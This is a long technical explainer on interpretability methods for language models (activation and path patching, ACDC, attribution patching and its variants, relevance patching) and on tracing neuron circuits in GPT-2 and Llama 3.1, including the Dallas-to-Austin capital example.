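*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) extended the search to MLP layers and, in one of them, to single neurons. Hanna, Liu and Variengien gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next number should be above 32. In the corrupted prompt, they replaced 32 with 01, which makes nearly every continuation valid. They measured the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid years. This difference averaged 81.7 percent.

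MLP layers 8 to 11 and one attention head had the largest direct effects on the output. The start year can reach these MLP layers only through attention. Hanna and colleagues searched backwards through each of the four layers and found seven heads in layers 5 to 9 that attend to the start year and copy it to the last position. MLP layer 8 acts mostly through the later MLP layers. Corrupting its direct path to the output reduced performance by 14 percent, while corrupting its indirect paths reduced it by 39 percent. For layer 10, the reductions were 56 percent for the direct path and 16 percent for the indirect paths.

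When only the circuit's paths received the clean prompt and all other paths received the corrupted one, the measure was 72.7 percent, nearly nine-tenths of the original. When the two prompts were swapped, it was −36.6 percent, so the model favoured invalid years.

They then patched the direct path from each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP layer 10 to the output. Most had almost no effect. No single neuron could compute "greater than", because a neuron always adds the same list of logit changes, scaled by its activation, while the boundary between valid and invalid years moves with the start year. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of the right pattern, and the top 100 or 200 produced a sharper one. These results cover only the last link in a neuron chain and don't show which earlier units drive each of those neurons.

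GPT-2 small also uses the circuit on prompts where doing so gives the wrong answer. If a prompt says that something "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model still predicts years after 32, through the same heads and MLP layers.

### Testing any set of paths

Hanna and colleagues' final test sent clean input along chosen paths and corrupted input along the rest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed this into a general method, in which a hypothesis is a list of the paths from input to output that matter. Consider a network with two layers, each of which adds its result to a running sum:

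$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ occurs four times, once for each path. If we give each occurrence its own label, the paths become separate inputs:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

To test whether $f_1$ uses $f_0$'s output, we set $x_3$ to the corrupted input and leave the other three clean. This requires computing $f_0$ twice, once for each path through it. A test that treated $f_0$ as a single unit would also change $f_0$'s direct contribution to the output.

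The score compares the error of the hypothesis with the error from corrupting everything. Write $G_H$ for the network in which only the listed paths receive the clean input $x_r$ and all others receive the corrupted input $x_c$, and $\delta$ for a measure of the difference between two outputs. Then

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\delta(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c))]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\delta(G(x_r),\, G(x_c))]}$$

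A perfect hypothesis scores 100 percent, a hypothesis that no path matters scores 0, and a misleading one can score below 0. Because the score is an average, a hypothesis can score well even if it fails completely on a few inputs.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test a well-known account of induction heads in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. After "I missed you so bad I missed you so", these heads predict "bad". In the simplest account, a first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position. A second-layer induction head then attends to the position after the earlier "so" and copies the word there. Tested separately, the links into the induction heads' values, queries and keys explained 64.1, 48.7 and about 53 percent of the effect respectively, where 0 percent is the score for assuming that these heads do nothing. Tested together,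 the links explained only 28.2 percent. Adding paths through which first-layer heads pass on the token at their own position raised the combined figure to 48.6 percent, which leaves about half of the effect dependent on other links.

### Corrupting and restoring give different answers

The two GPT-2 circuits came from noising, which inserts corrupted values into a clean run. Zhang and Nanda's three runs use denoising, which inserts clean values into a corrupted run. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same unit.

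Suppose the output is the larger of $A$ and $B$, and both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If we corrupt only $A$ in the clean run, the output is still $\max(0, 1) = 1$. If we restore only $A$ in the corrupted run, the output returns to its clean value, $\max(1, 0) = 1$. The same holds for $B$, so each unit looks useless when corrupted alone but sufficient when restored alone.

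If the output is the smaller of the two, the pattern reverses. Corrupting either unit gives $\min(0, 1) = 0$ and removes the behaviour, and restoring either alone leaves the output at 0. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to OR and AND gates. Gated neurons can behave like AND gates because they multiply two inputs. With a gate product of 3 and an input product of 2 on the clean prompt, the activation is about 5.7. If both products are 0 on the corrupted prompt, corrupting either one brings the activation to 0, and restoring either one alone leaves it at 0.

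Noising and denoising can also give different results along a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour, so noising finds the whole chain. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the effects of the earlier parts. Restoring a late neuron can therefore restore the answer without showing what activated that neuron.

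*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, supports both noising and denoising. By default, it uses noising to test which units are necessary. It can also use denoising to test which are sufficient.

### Choosing the corrupted prompt and the measure

Earlier experiments often corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words, instead of replacing the words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effects of the MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with an earlier claim about where the model recalls facts. The peak was hardly visible when words were replaced. Across settings, it was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words.

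On the indirect-object task, noise made head 0.10 look harmful, although it normally helps to detect the repeated name, and the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states that don't occur in normal use, and they recommend replacing words instead. Patching with replaced words can miss units too. If the clean prompt repeats "John" and the corrupted one repeats "Mary", it can't find a unit that registers only that some name occurs twice, because that unit has the same activation on both prompts.

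Activation patching of whole heads detected only one of the three name movers, even when it used replaced words and measured the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the full circuit required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

They prefer the logit difference to probability, partly because probability can miss units that work against the right answer. Probability also exaggerates some effects and hides others. In a choice between two words, a unit that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of the right answer from 50 to 88 percent if the difference was 0 before, but only from 98.2 to 99.8 percent if it was 4.

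The logit difference can also mislead. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model may look like a partial recovery. In the Eiffel Tower example, where $m$ was 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted one, a patch that made both cities equally unlikely would bring $m$ to 0 and score 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda advise also checking the logits of the individual answers.

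### Self-repair

In a real model, a substitute may become active only after the original component is knocked out, whereas both units in the example of the larger of two values were active from the start. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. The backup heads had taken over, and one of the negative name movers had begun to contribute to the right answer.

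*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar behaviour in factual recall, where removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, later parts of the model made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that contributes 2 points to the logit difference would lower the difference by only about 0.6.

Part of this repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head's output can shrink the vector in the stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number. If the divisor falls from 8 to 6, every remaining contribution grows by a third. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolates this effect by using a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, because no other part of the model could have compensated for that head. In other cases, MLP layers and other heads also contribute to the repair,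 but the amounts are so noisy that they are hard to summarise in one figure.

Nobody has established why models have backup heads, which contribute little until something else fails. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. Path patching avoids much of the problem of backup heads compensating for a change, because it holds later heads fixed while measuring a direct link. The problem returns when researchers ablate many units at once to check a finished circuit. It is also unclear whether a complete explanation should include the backup heads.

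### Counting the runs

Testing the direct effect of every head in GPT-2 small on the output takes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts. The model has 9,504 pairs of heads in which the sender is in an earlier layer than the receiver. Each receiver has a query, a key and a value, so there are 28,512 links between heads. Many links can share the stored activations, but each needs its own final run, which is feasible for a small model.

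Testing every link is impractical for neurons. GPT-2 small has 36,864 of them, which form about 623 million pairs across layers. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over more than 200 pairs of prompts. With 200 prompt pairs, testing every pair of neurons would take about 125 billion runs, or four years at a thousand runs a second, even without treating token positions separately. Searching backwards takes far fewer runs because it tests only links into neurons already found. Even so, a single step back from ten important neurons in MLP layer 10 would involve 307,200 possible links from neurons in earlier layers.

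### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the backward search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the complete graph $G$ of the model and visits the nodes from output to input. At each node it takes the incoming edges one by one and replaces the value passing along the edge with its value on the corrupted prompt. It deletes the edge permanently if

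$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $H$ is the graph so far, $H_{\text{new}}$ is the same graph without the edge, and $\tau$ is a threshold chosen in advance. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the output probabilities of the reduced graph differ from those of the full model. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges between heads and MLP layers, and Hanna and colleagues had found all 68 by hand. Other results were less reliable. On two tiny transformers built to carry out known programs, ACDC did poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. In one case the order in which it tested the edges changed the outcome. This can happen in the example of the larger of two values. If ACDC tests $A$ first, it deletes $A$ because the output doesn't change,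 and then it has to keep $B$. In the opposite order it keeps $A$, so either way the circuit contains only half of the mechanism.

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (November 2025), in *APP*, object that automated methods like ACDC can give noisy circuits and may omit parts that work against the right answer. Their method, Accelerated Path Patching, reduces the number of heads to search. It begins with pruning, which shrinks a network using little compute. One pruning score multiplies the size of a head's weights by the difference between its inputs on the clean and the corrupted prompts, so heads that respond to the fact under study tend to score higher. The method also uses a standard pruning score to keep heads that matter to the task but respond alike to both prompts. It then applies path patching to every head selected by either score.

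Andersen and colleagues tried this on five tasks in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Pruning removed 56 percent of the heads on average, and the whole procedure was 59.63 to 93.27 percent faster than ordinary path patching and used 2.45 to 14.87 times fewer floating-point operations. The circuits were somewhat worse, restoring 70.42 percent of the logit difference on average, compared with 76.00 percent for ordinary path patching. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 large, the faster method found 92 heads that restored 68.33 percent, while ordinary path patching found 193 that restored 92.60 percent.

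Accelerated Path Patching searches only attention heads. Even if its largest saving also applied to neurons, there would still be about 42 million pairs of neurons to test in GPT-2 small for each pair of prompts. Researchers who trace neurons therefore usually use gradients to estimate the effects of all the links in a few runs.

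## Estimating every link at once with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run for each change it tests. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a faster substitute, estimates the effect of each change from the gradient of the metric. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all units.

### From a swap to a slope

The gradient of the logit difference $m$ with respect to an activation $a$, written $\partial m/\partial a$, is the rate at which $m$ changes when $a$ changes slightly and the rest of the model responds normally. Software computes it in a backward pass, which works from the output towards the input, multiplying the slopes of the steps along each path and adding the results for all paths. Training a network requires the same calculation, so standard libraries do it efficiently.

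In the earlier example, each unit of neuron $A$'s activation adds 2 to $B$'s input. Suppose $B$ is a ReLU neuron that other inputs keep active, and each unit of its activation raises the logit difference by 2. Ignoring normalisation, the direct path has a slope of $2 \times 2 = 4$. Each unit of $A$ also raises the clearing neuron $C$ by 1, and each unit of $C$ subtracts 2 from $B$'s input, so the path through $C$ has a slope of $1 \times (-2) \times 2 = -4$. The gradient is the sum of the two slopes, which is 0, so it measures the total effect, as activation patching does.

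To predict what happens when a corrupted value $a'$ replaces the clean value $a$, attribution patching extends the slope in a straight line:

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The right-hand side is the unit's attribution score. If a neuron's activation is 5.7 on the Dallas prompt and 0.3 on the Oakland prompt, and its gradient is 0.2, its score is $(0.3 - 5.7) \times 0.2 = -1.08$, so corrupting the neuron should lower the logit difference by about 1.1. For a head or a layer, whose output is a vector, the score is the dot product of the change in output and the gradient.

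Attribution patching needs three passes. A forward pass on each of the two prompts gives the activations, and a backward pass from the clean run gives the gradients. Activation patching would need a separate run for every node. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

### One backward pass for all links

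Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same approximation to the links of the graph and called it edge attribution patching, or EAP. Let $z_u$ be what unit $u$ writes to the stream on the clean prompt, $z_u'$ what it writes on the corrupted one, and $x_v$ the input of a later unit $v$. The score of the link is

$$(z_u' - z_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

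The input $x_v$ is the sum of the outputs of earlier units. A given small change to $x_v$ has the same effect whichever unit it comes from, so all links into $v$ share one gradient, which the backward pass computes anyway.

For two neurons at the same position, if we ignore normalisation and the target has a single input vector, the score is the change in the source's activation times the virtual weight times the effect of the target's input on the answer. With 200 pairs of prompts, scoring every pair of neurons in GPT-2 small takes 600 passes and a great many multiplications of stored numbers, instead of 125 billion runs.

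Syed and colleagues kept the links with the largest absolute scores and compared them with circuits that other researchers had found by hand for the indirect-object task, the greater-than task and Python docstring completion. EAP recovered two of the three circuits better than ACDC. But on the docstring task, its scores matched real patching results poorly ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be about twice as large. When the team gradually moved one badly estimated link from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change. EAP can still find a circuit if it ranks the important links near the top. Running ACDC on the links EAP had kept improved the result further.

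EAP also can't use ACDC's measure, the divergence from the full model's output probabilities. On the unaltered clean run, this divergence is 0, its lowest possible value, so every gradient is 0.

### Flat gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient can also be zero when a large change would matter. Suppose $y = \min(v, 1)$, and $v$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Switching from the clean value to the corrupted one lowers the output by 1. But the gradient at $v = 3$ is 0, so attribution patching predicts no change. Taking the gradient on the corrupted prompt instead overestimates the change, because the gradient at $v = 0$ is 1 and the predicted change is 3.

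Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to measure the influence of a network's inputs. The method averages the gradient along the path between the two values. In the example, the gradient is 1 while $v$ is between 0 and 1, and 0 while it is between 1 and 3. The average is $1/3$, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives the correct answer of 1. In practice one estimates the average from a limited number of points. Ten evenly spaced points from 0.3 to 3 give 0.9, and five from 0.6 to 3 give 0.6.

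Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this method with EAP. Their EAP-IG blends the initial token vectors of the two prompts in different proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients:

$$(z_u' - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{blend } k}$$

The EAP-IG experiments used $n = 5$, which in theory makes the method five times slower than EAP. The gradient of the divergence is no longer zero on a blend, so EAP-IG can use the divergence as its measure.

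They tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 links between heads and MLP layers. EAP-IG's improvement over EAP varied a great deal between tasks. On the greater-than task, EAP-IG's smaller circuits were about 0.1 more faithful than EAP's. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 links, partly because EAP had missed the essential link from the token vectors to the first MLP layer. On the indirect-object task, with the logit difference as the measure, both methods' circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching scores soon exceeded 0.8.

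EAP-IG did not consistently estimate effect sizes more accurately than EAP, and its ranking of all links matched the ranking from real patching less closely than EAP's did. It did better than EAP among the 50 or so most important links, and Hanna and colleagues think this is why its circuits are more faithful.

Integrated gradients has several versions for units inside a network, and they can give different results. Suppose a neuron stays at 0 during the first half of the blending and then rises evenly to 1, and the output is the square of its activation. The true effect is 1. EAP-IG gives 0.5 because it averages the gradient over the whole blending, including the half in which the neuron doesn't change. Arora and colleagues regard a version called conductance as the most principled, because it weights each gradient by how much the neuron changes at that point, which gives 1 in this example.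 Another version changes the neuron's own activation in even steps and also gives 1, but it has to be repeated for each layer, so the computation it needs grows with the depth of the model.

### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues looked for important units that attribution patching misses and identified two common causes. The first is attention close to 0 or 1, where the softmax curve is nearly flat. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and on the clean prompt the first scores 6 points higher than the second. The head puts 0.998 of its attention on the first position. If the corrupted query makes the two scores equal, that share falls to 0.5, but the gradient at the clean value predicts a drop of only 0.015, about a thirtieth of the real one.

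The remedy is to calculate the new attention pattern exactly for each changed query or key, and to use gradients only for the steps that follow. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 4 and an indirect effect of −3.5, so its total effect is 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect slightly and gives −4, the total comes out as 0 and the neuron disappears from the list. To prevent this, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results:

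$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\,\text{score with layer } \ell \text{ blocked}\,\right|$$

Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect reveals the direct effect of 4. Blocking each layer in turn takes 32 additional backward passes for a model with 32 layers.

The combined method, AtP\*, produces a shortlist of units. Kramár and colleagues then test these units by real activation patching, starting with the highest scores, to remove false positives. To estimate what the shortlist has missed, they patch random groups of the remaining units. If these groups have little effect, the shortlist probably hasn't missed a unit with a large effect. In Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, most of the improvement among attention units on one type of prompt came from correcting the queries and keys.

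### Adding the curvature

The straight-line prediction fails because the metric curves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which measures the curvature:

$$m(a + \delta) - m(a) \approx \delta\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a} + \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^2\,\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial a^2}$$

If $m = a^2$ and $a$ goes from 3 to 1, the true change in $m$ is −8. The gradient estimate is $-2 \times 6 = -12$, and the second term adds 4, giving exactly −8. When the change is large, the method divides it into smaller steps and corrects each one.

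The relevant curvature came mainly from the rest of the network, not from the unit's own nonlinearity. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. On the indirect-object task in Llama 3.1 8B, the average error for the five most important components fell from 19.8 percent of the range of true effects to 8.4 percent with one correction and 3.5 percent with five steps. On factual prompts in the same model, five steps reduced the error only from 53.2 to 48.7 percent. In one small model, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

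For neurons measured after the nonlinearity, the correction reduced the error by only 2 to 7 percent, compared with 72 to 90 percent for attention heads. It also can't fix the estimate for the flat function $\min(v, 1)$ in one step, because the curvature at $v = 3$ is zero too. The correction needs its own backward pass for each component, so it loses much of the speed of attribution patching. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only components with a high "reliability score". But this score is the size of the one-step correction divided by the first estimate, so calculating it requires calculating the correction first. Selecting components this way can save work only when the correction takes several steps.

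### Relevance patching, rule by rule

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the single backward pass but changes what it computes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues adapted it in *RelP* (2025) from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass treats some of the quantities that depend on the input as constants, fixed at their values on this prompt. Square brackets in the table mark these constants.

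| Step | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x_i / r$ | $x_i / [r]$ |
| SiLU | $x\,\sigma(x)$ | $x\,[\sigma(x)]$ |
| Attention | $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ | $\sum_j [A_{ij}]\, v_j$ |
| Product of two inputs | $g\,u$ | half the usual gradient to each |

Here $r$ is the factor by which the layer divides the vector, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid inside SiLU. An input's credit is its value times its gradient, and the rules are meant to make the credits of all inputs sum to the output.

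Plain gradients fail this test at the normalisation step. For example, dividing the vector $(3, 4)$ by its length, 5, gives a first output of 0.6. Increasing the first input also increases the length, so the gradient of this output with respect to the first input is only 0.128, and that input's credit is $3 \times 0.128 = 0.384$. The second input affects this output only through the length, and its credit is −0.384. The credits sum to zero because doubling the vector would leave the output unchanged. If the length is frozen at 5, the first input gets the full 0.6 and the second gets nothing.

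For an input of 3, SiLU's sigmoid is 0.953 and its output is 2.86. The plain gradient is 1.088, because a larger input also raises the sigmoid, so the credit is 3.26. With the sigmoid frozen, the gradient is 0.953 and the credit is 2.86, matching the output. The difference matters more at an input of about −1.28, where SiLU reaches its lowest value, −0.28. The curve is flat there, so the plain credit is 0, while the frozen rule gives −0.28.

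Freezing the attention pattern makes a head's output a fixed weighted sum of what it reads from each position, so the output can be divided exactly among those positions. But as in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, the units that determined where the head attends get no credit for it. Freezing the normalisation similarly hides neurons that change the model's confidence by increasing the divisor in the final normalisation.

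The last rule, the half rule, halves the credit given to each factor of the product in a gated neuron. For $2 \times 3 = 6$, the gradient with respect to the first factor is 3, so its credit would be $2 \times 3 = 6$. The second factor would also get $3 \times 2 = 6$, for a total of 12, twice the output. The half rule gives each factor 3, which adds up to 6. Without it, credit would double each time a path passed through a gated MLP layer. Arora and colleagues prove that all four rules together conserve credit from layer to layer, which integrated gradients does only by averaging over many points.

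Conservation does not guarantee that a rule will predict a swap's effect accurately. If we set only the factor 2 to zero, the product falls by 6. The plain gradient predicts this correctly, while the half rule predicts 3. If we set both factors to zero, the product still falls by 6, but here the half rule is correct and the plain gradients predict 12. Both factors of a gated neuron read the same stream, so a change in an earlier unit will often affect both, but not always to the same degree.

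### How closely RelP matches real patching

RelP scores a unit by multiplying the difference between the unit's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient from the frozen model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared these scores with the results of real activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 large, scores from plain attribution patching were almost uncorrelated with the real effects (0.006), while RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956. The improvement was smaller for the outputs of attention layers.

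RelP's advantage is less clear for links between whole heads and MLP layers. Arora and colleagues tested it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, using Llama 3.1 models. The score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness over circuits of all sizes, so lower is better. In their table, RelP and plain EAP tie at 0.08 on average and EAP-IG scores 0.10, although they call RelP the best-performing method. RelP came third on one of the five tasks, a set of easy science questions. Evidence that RelP is useful for tracing neurons therefore has to come from tests on neurons.

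### Scoring a link between two neurons

Arora and colleagues extended RelP to links between individual MLP neurons. For a source $s$ and a target $t$ on a single prompt, the score is

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

with the derivative taken in the frozen model. It is the part of the target's activation that comes from the source. No corrupted prompt is necessary, because the comparison is with a source activation of zero.

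A target may receive a lot from a source and still have little effect on the answer. They therefore convert the score into what they call attribution flow:

$$F_{s \to t} = \frac{E_{s \to t}}{a_t}\,R_t$$

where $R_t$ is the target's own RelP score for the output. Suppose the target has an activation of 4, of which the source supplies 2.4, and the target contributes 1.5 to the logits. The flow is $2.4/4 \times 1.5 = 0.9$, so 0.9 of the logits runs through this link. Dividing by $a_t$ also takes care of signs. If the target had an activation of −4, with −2.4 from the source, and still contributed 1.5, the flow would again be 0.9.

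For a gated target, the rules combine the two virtual weights into one number. Let $g$ be the target's gate product and $u$ its input product, and let the source contribute $\Delta g$ and $\Delta u$ to them. Then

$$E_{s \to t} = \frac{\sigma(g)}{2}\,(u\,\Delta g + g\,\Delta u)$$

A link's score can differ from the source's actual effect, measured by removing it. In the earlier example of a gated neuron, $A$ subtracted 3 from the gate product and added 6 to the input product. When the other units contributed 4 to the gate and 1 to the input, $A$ raised $B$'s activation from 3.9 to 5.1. The products are then $g = 1$ and $u = 7$, and the link score is $0.366 \times (7 \times (-3) + 1 \times 6) = -5.5$. The other units score 10.6, so the scores correctly add up to 5.1, but $A$'s score has the opposite sign from its actual effect. When the other units contribute 1 to each product instead, the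 score is −2.0, much closer to the actual effect of −2.4. It is therefore still worth using ablation to check any link that matters to an explanation.

### Why blocked gradients give direct effects

The derivative of a target with respect to a source measures the total effect, including effects that pass through other neurons. To isolate the direct effect, Arora and colleagues treat the outputs of all MLP layers between the source and the target as constants in the backward pass. This makes the gradient zero along any path through those layers, leaving only the path straight along the residual stream and the paths through attention heads, whose patterns are already frozen.

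In the example with the clearing neuron, the link from $A$ to $B$ scores 0 with nothing blocked and 6 with $C$'s layer blocked. The graph shows $C$'s influence separately, through links from $A$ to $C$ and from $C$ to $B$. If the link from $A$ to $B$ measured the total effect, the graph would count the route through $C$ twice.

Blocking freezes everything between the two neurons, so the score for their link depends on the virtual weights described earlier, scaled by the attention and normalisation values for this prompt.

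### The agreement benchmark

The main test of these methods on neurons is the subject-verb agreement benchmark mentioned earlier, which Marks and colleagues designed. It has four kinds of sentence beginnings. The simplest are pairs like "The parents" and "The parent". In the others, a relative clause or a phrase complicates the choice of verb. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" calls for "have", while the corrupted version, "The secretary near the cars", calls for "has". Arora and colleagues calculated attribution scores on 300 pairs of each kind and kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit. They then evaluated the circuit on 40 new pairs by mean-ablating everything else in the original, unfrozen model.

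They first compared the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B with the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs, using integrated gradients for both. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates with similar scores. They suspect that the separate nonlinearity of each neuron makes the model more likely to use neurons individually. The important neurons were also spread more evenly through the model, while the important output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

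This may explain why neurons have done poorly in some tests. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Pythia-70M, they needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the behaviour, while about 100 learned features explained most of it. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons with features treated the coordinates of the MLP output as neurons, which is the worse of the two options.

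With integrated gradients, circuits of Llama's neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. RelP closed that gap. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has 458,752 neurons at each token position, so the circuit had fewer than one neuron for every 2,000 at a single position. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in this experiment.

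Neurons also did well when Arora and colleagues compared each activation with zero instead of using corrupted prompts in the training data. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, circuits of neurons were again far smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, by a factor of about 100 in the smaller model. Arora and colleagues call neurons in these models "competitive" with features, a weaker claim than saying they are equal. All these results concern one grammatical rule in short, uniform sentences. A behaviour that draws on more knowledge could need many more neurons.

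### Testing the links

Tracing a chain requires knowing which neurons drive which, and a set of 200 neurons doesn't show this. To test the links, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in Llama and scored the links between them by attribution flow. They then removed the weakest links and dropped any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing link.

RelP with blocked gradients gave the best results. It reached over 80 percent faithfulness with about 100,000 links, and did better than both RelP without blocking and a ten-step version of integrated gradients. Its advantage over unblocked RelP supports using direct effects, since the two methods otherwise follow the same rules.

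Arora and colleagues say the 100,000 links kept are 10 percent of the candidates, but they also say there are at most 500,000 candidates. That maximum is correct for 1,000 neurons if each pair can have one link, since $1{,}000 \times 999 / 2 = 499{,}500$. The links kept are therefore 20 percent of the maximum, and a larger share of the candidates if some pairs, such as two neurons in the same layer, cannot be linked. If 10 percent is right, the number kept must be closer to 50,000.

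Even 50,000 links would average 50 incoming links for each of the 1,000 neurons, and 100,000 would average 100. Specifying how the neurons are connected evidently takes far more detail than listing the ones that matter. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit already has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

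## Two behaviours traced to named neurons

A circuit with hundreds of neurons is easier to follow if we pick out and test the neurons whose roles seem clear. Arora and colleagues did this for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

### From Dallas to Austin

They wrote 50 questions of this kind and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained to answer as a chat assistant. Each prompt includes the start of the reply, "Answer:", so the model's next word should be the capital.

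There were no corrupted prompts in this experiment. Arora and colleagues took the sum of the five highest logits as the output to explain, scored the neurons with RelP, and kept a neuron if its score $R$ satisfied

$$R \ge 0.005 \times (\text{sum of the five highest logits})$$

If the five logits add up to 100, a neuron has to contribute at least 0.5. This measure can include neurons that the logit difference would miss. If a neuron raises "Austin" and four other candidates equally, its effects cancel out in a logit difference, but it gets a high score here. As written, the condition also excludes every neuron with a negative score, so a neuron that lowers the combined logits of the likely answers can't appear in the circuit.

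For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. If each contributes at least 0.5 percent, their scores add up to more than 128 percent of the total. The sum can exceed 100 percent because a neuron and the earlier neurons that drive it both get credit for the same contribution.

Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons by hand, including L23/N306 (layer 23, neuron 306) and L2/N4786. These neurons are always active and appeared in every dataset at many token positions, so they reveal little about how the model handles state capitals specifically. The graph therefore shows what is specific to the task and may omit neurons the model needs to produce "Austin".

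From the 257 neurons, they then chose 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | L0/N12136− (mainly Houston), L5/N8659+ (various places in Texas) |
| State | 6 | L2/N5246+ (several languages), L19/N4478+ (statehood) |
| Texas | 2 | L6/N10965−, L21/N3093+ |
| Capital | 6 | L3/N14335− (English only), L19/N2520− (Washington, D.C.) |
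| Say a capital | 4 | L23/N8079−, L17/N3663+ |
| Say Austin | 3 | L30/N8371+ (words ending in "un"), L31/N4876+ |

The plus or minus sign gives the sign of the neuron's activation, since a gated neuron can have a different role for each.

The layers are in the right order for a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The Dallas neurons are in layers 0 and 5, the Texas neurons in layers 6 and 21, the "say a capital" neurons in layers 17 to 23, and the "say Austin" neurons in layers 30 and 31. But some neurons fit their group's name only loosely. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". The 23 neurons are only 9 percent of those that passed the threshold, so the chain leaves out most of the circuit.

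Lindsey and colleagues had found a similar chain in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model internally inferred that Dallas is in Texas, then predicted "Austin" from "Texas" and "say a capital". Lindsey and colleagues traced learned features in the stand-in model of Ameisen and colleagues. Tracing Llama's neurons avoids the errors of such a stand-in because the neurons are part of the original model.

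Arora and colleagues find it striking that their six groups match the earlier categories, because both the model and the units are different. However, they knew the categories when they chose the 23 neurons. The match shows that the 257 neurons include all six kinds, but it is weaker evidence that someone who had never seen the earlier circuit would have sorted the neurons the same way.

### Steering the groups

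To test the groups, Arora and colleagues used steering, which multiplies the activations of chosen neurons by a factor $\alpha$ and lets the effects carry through the rest of the model. A factor of 1 changes nothing, a factor of 0 is zero ablation, and a negative factor flips the sign of the activations. With $\alpha = -4$, an activation of 3 becomes −12.

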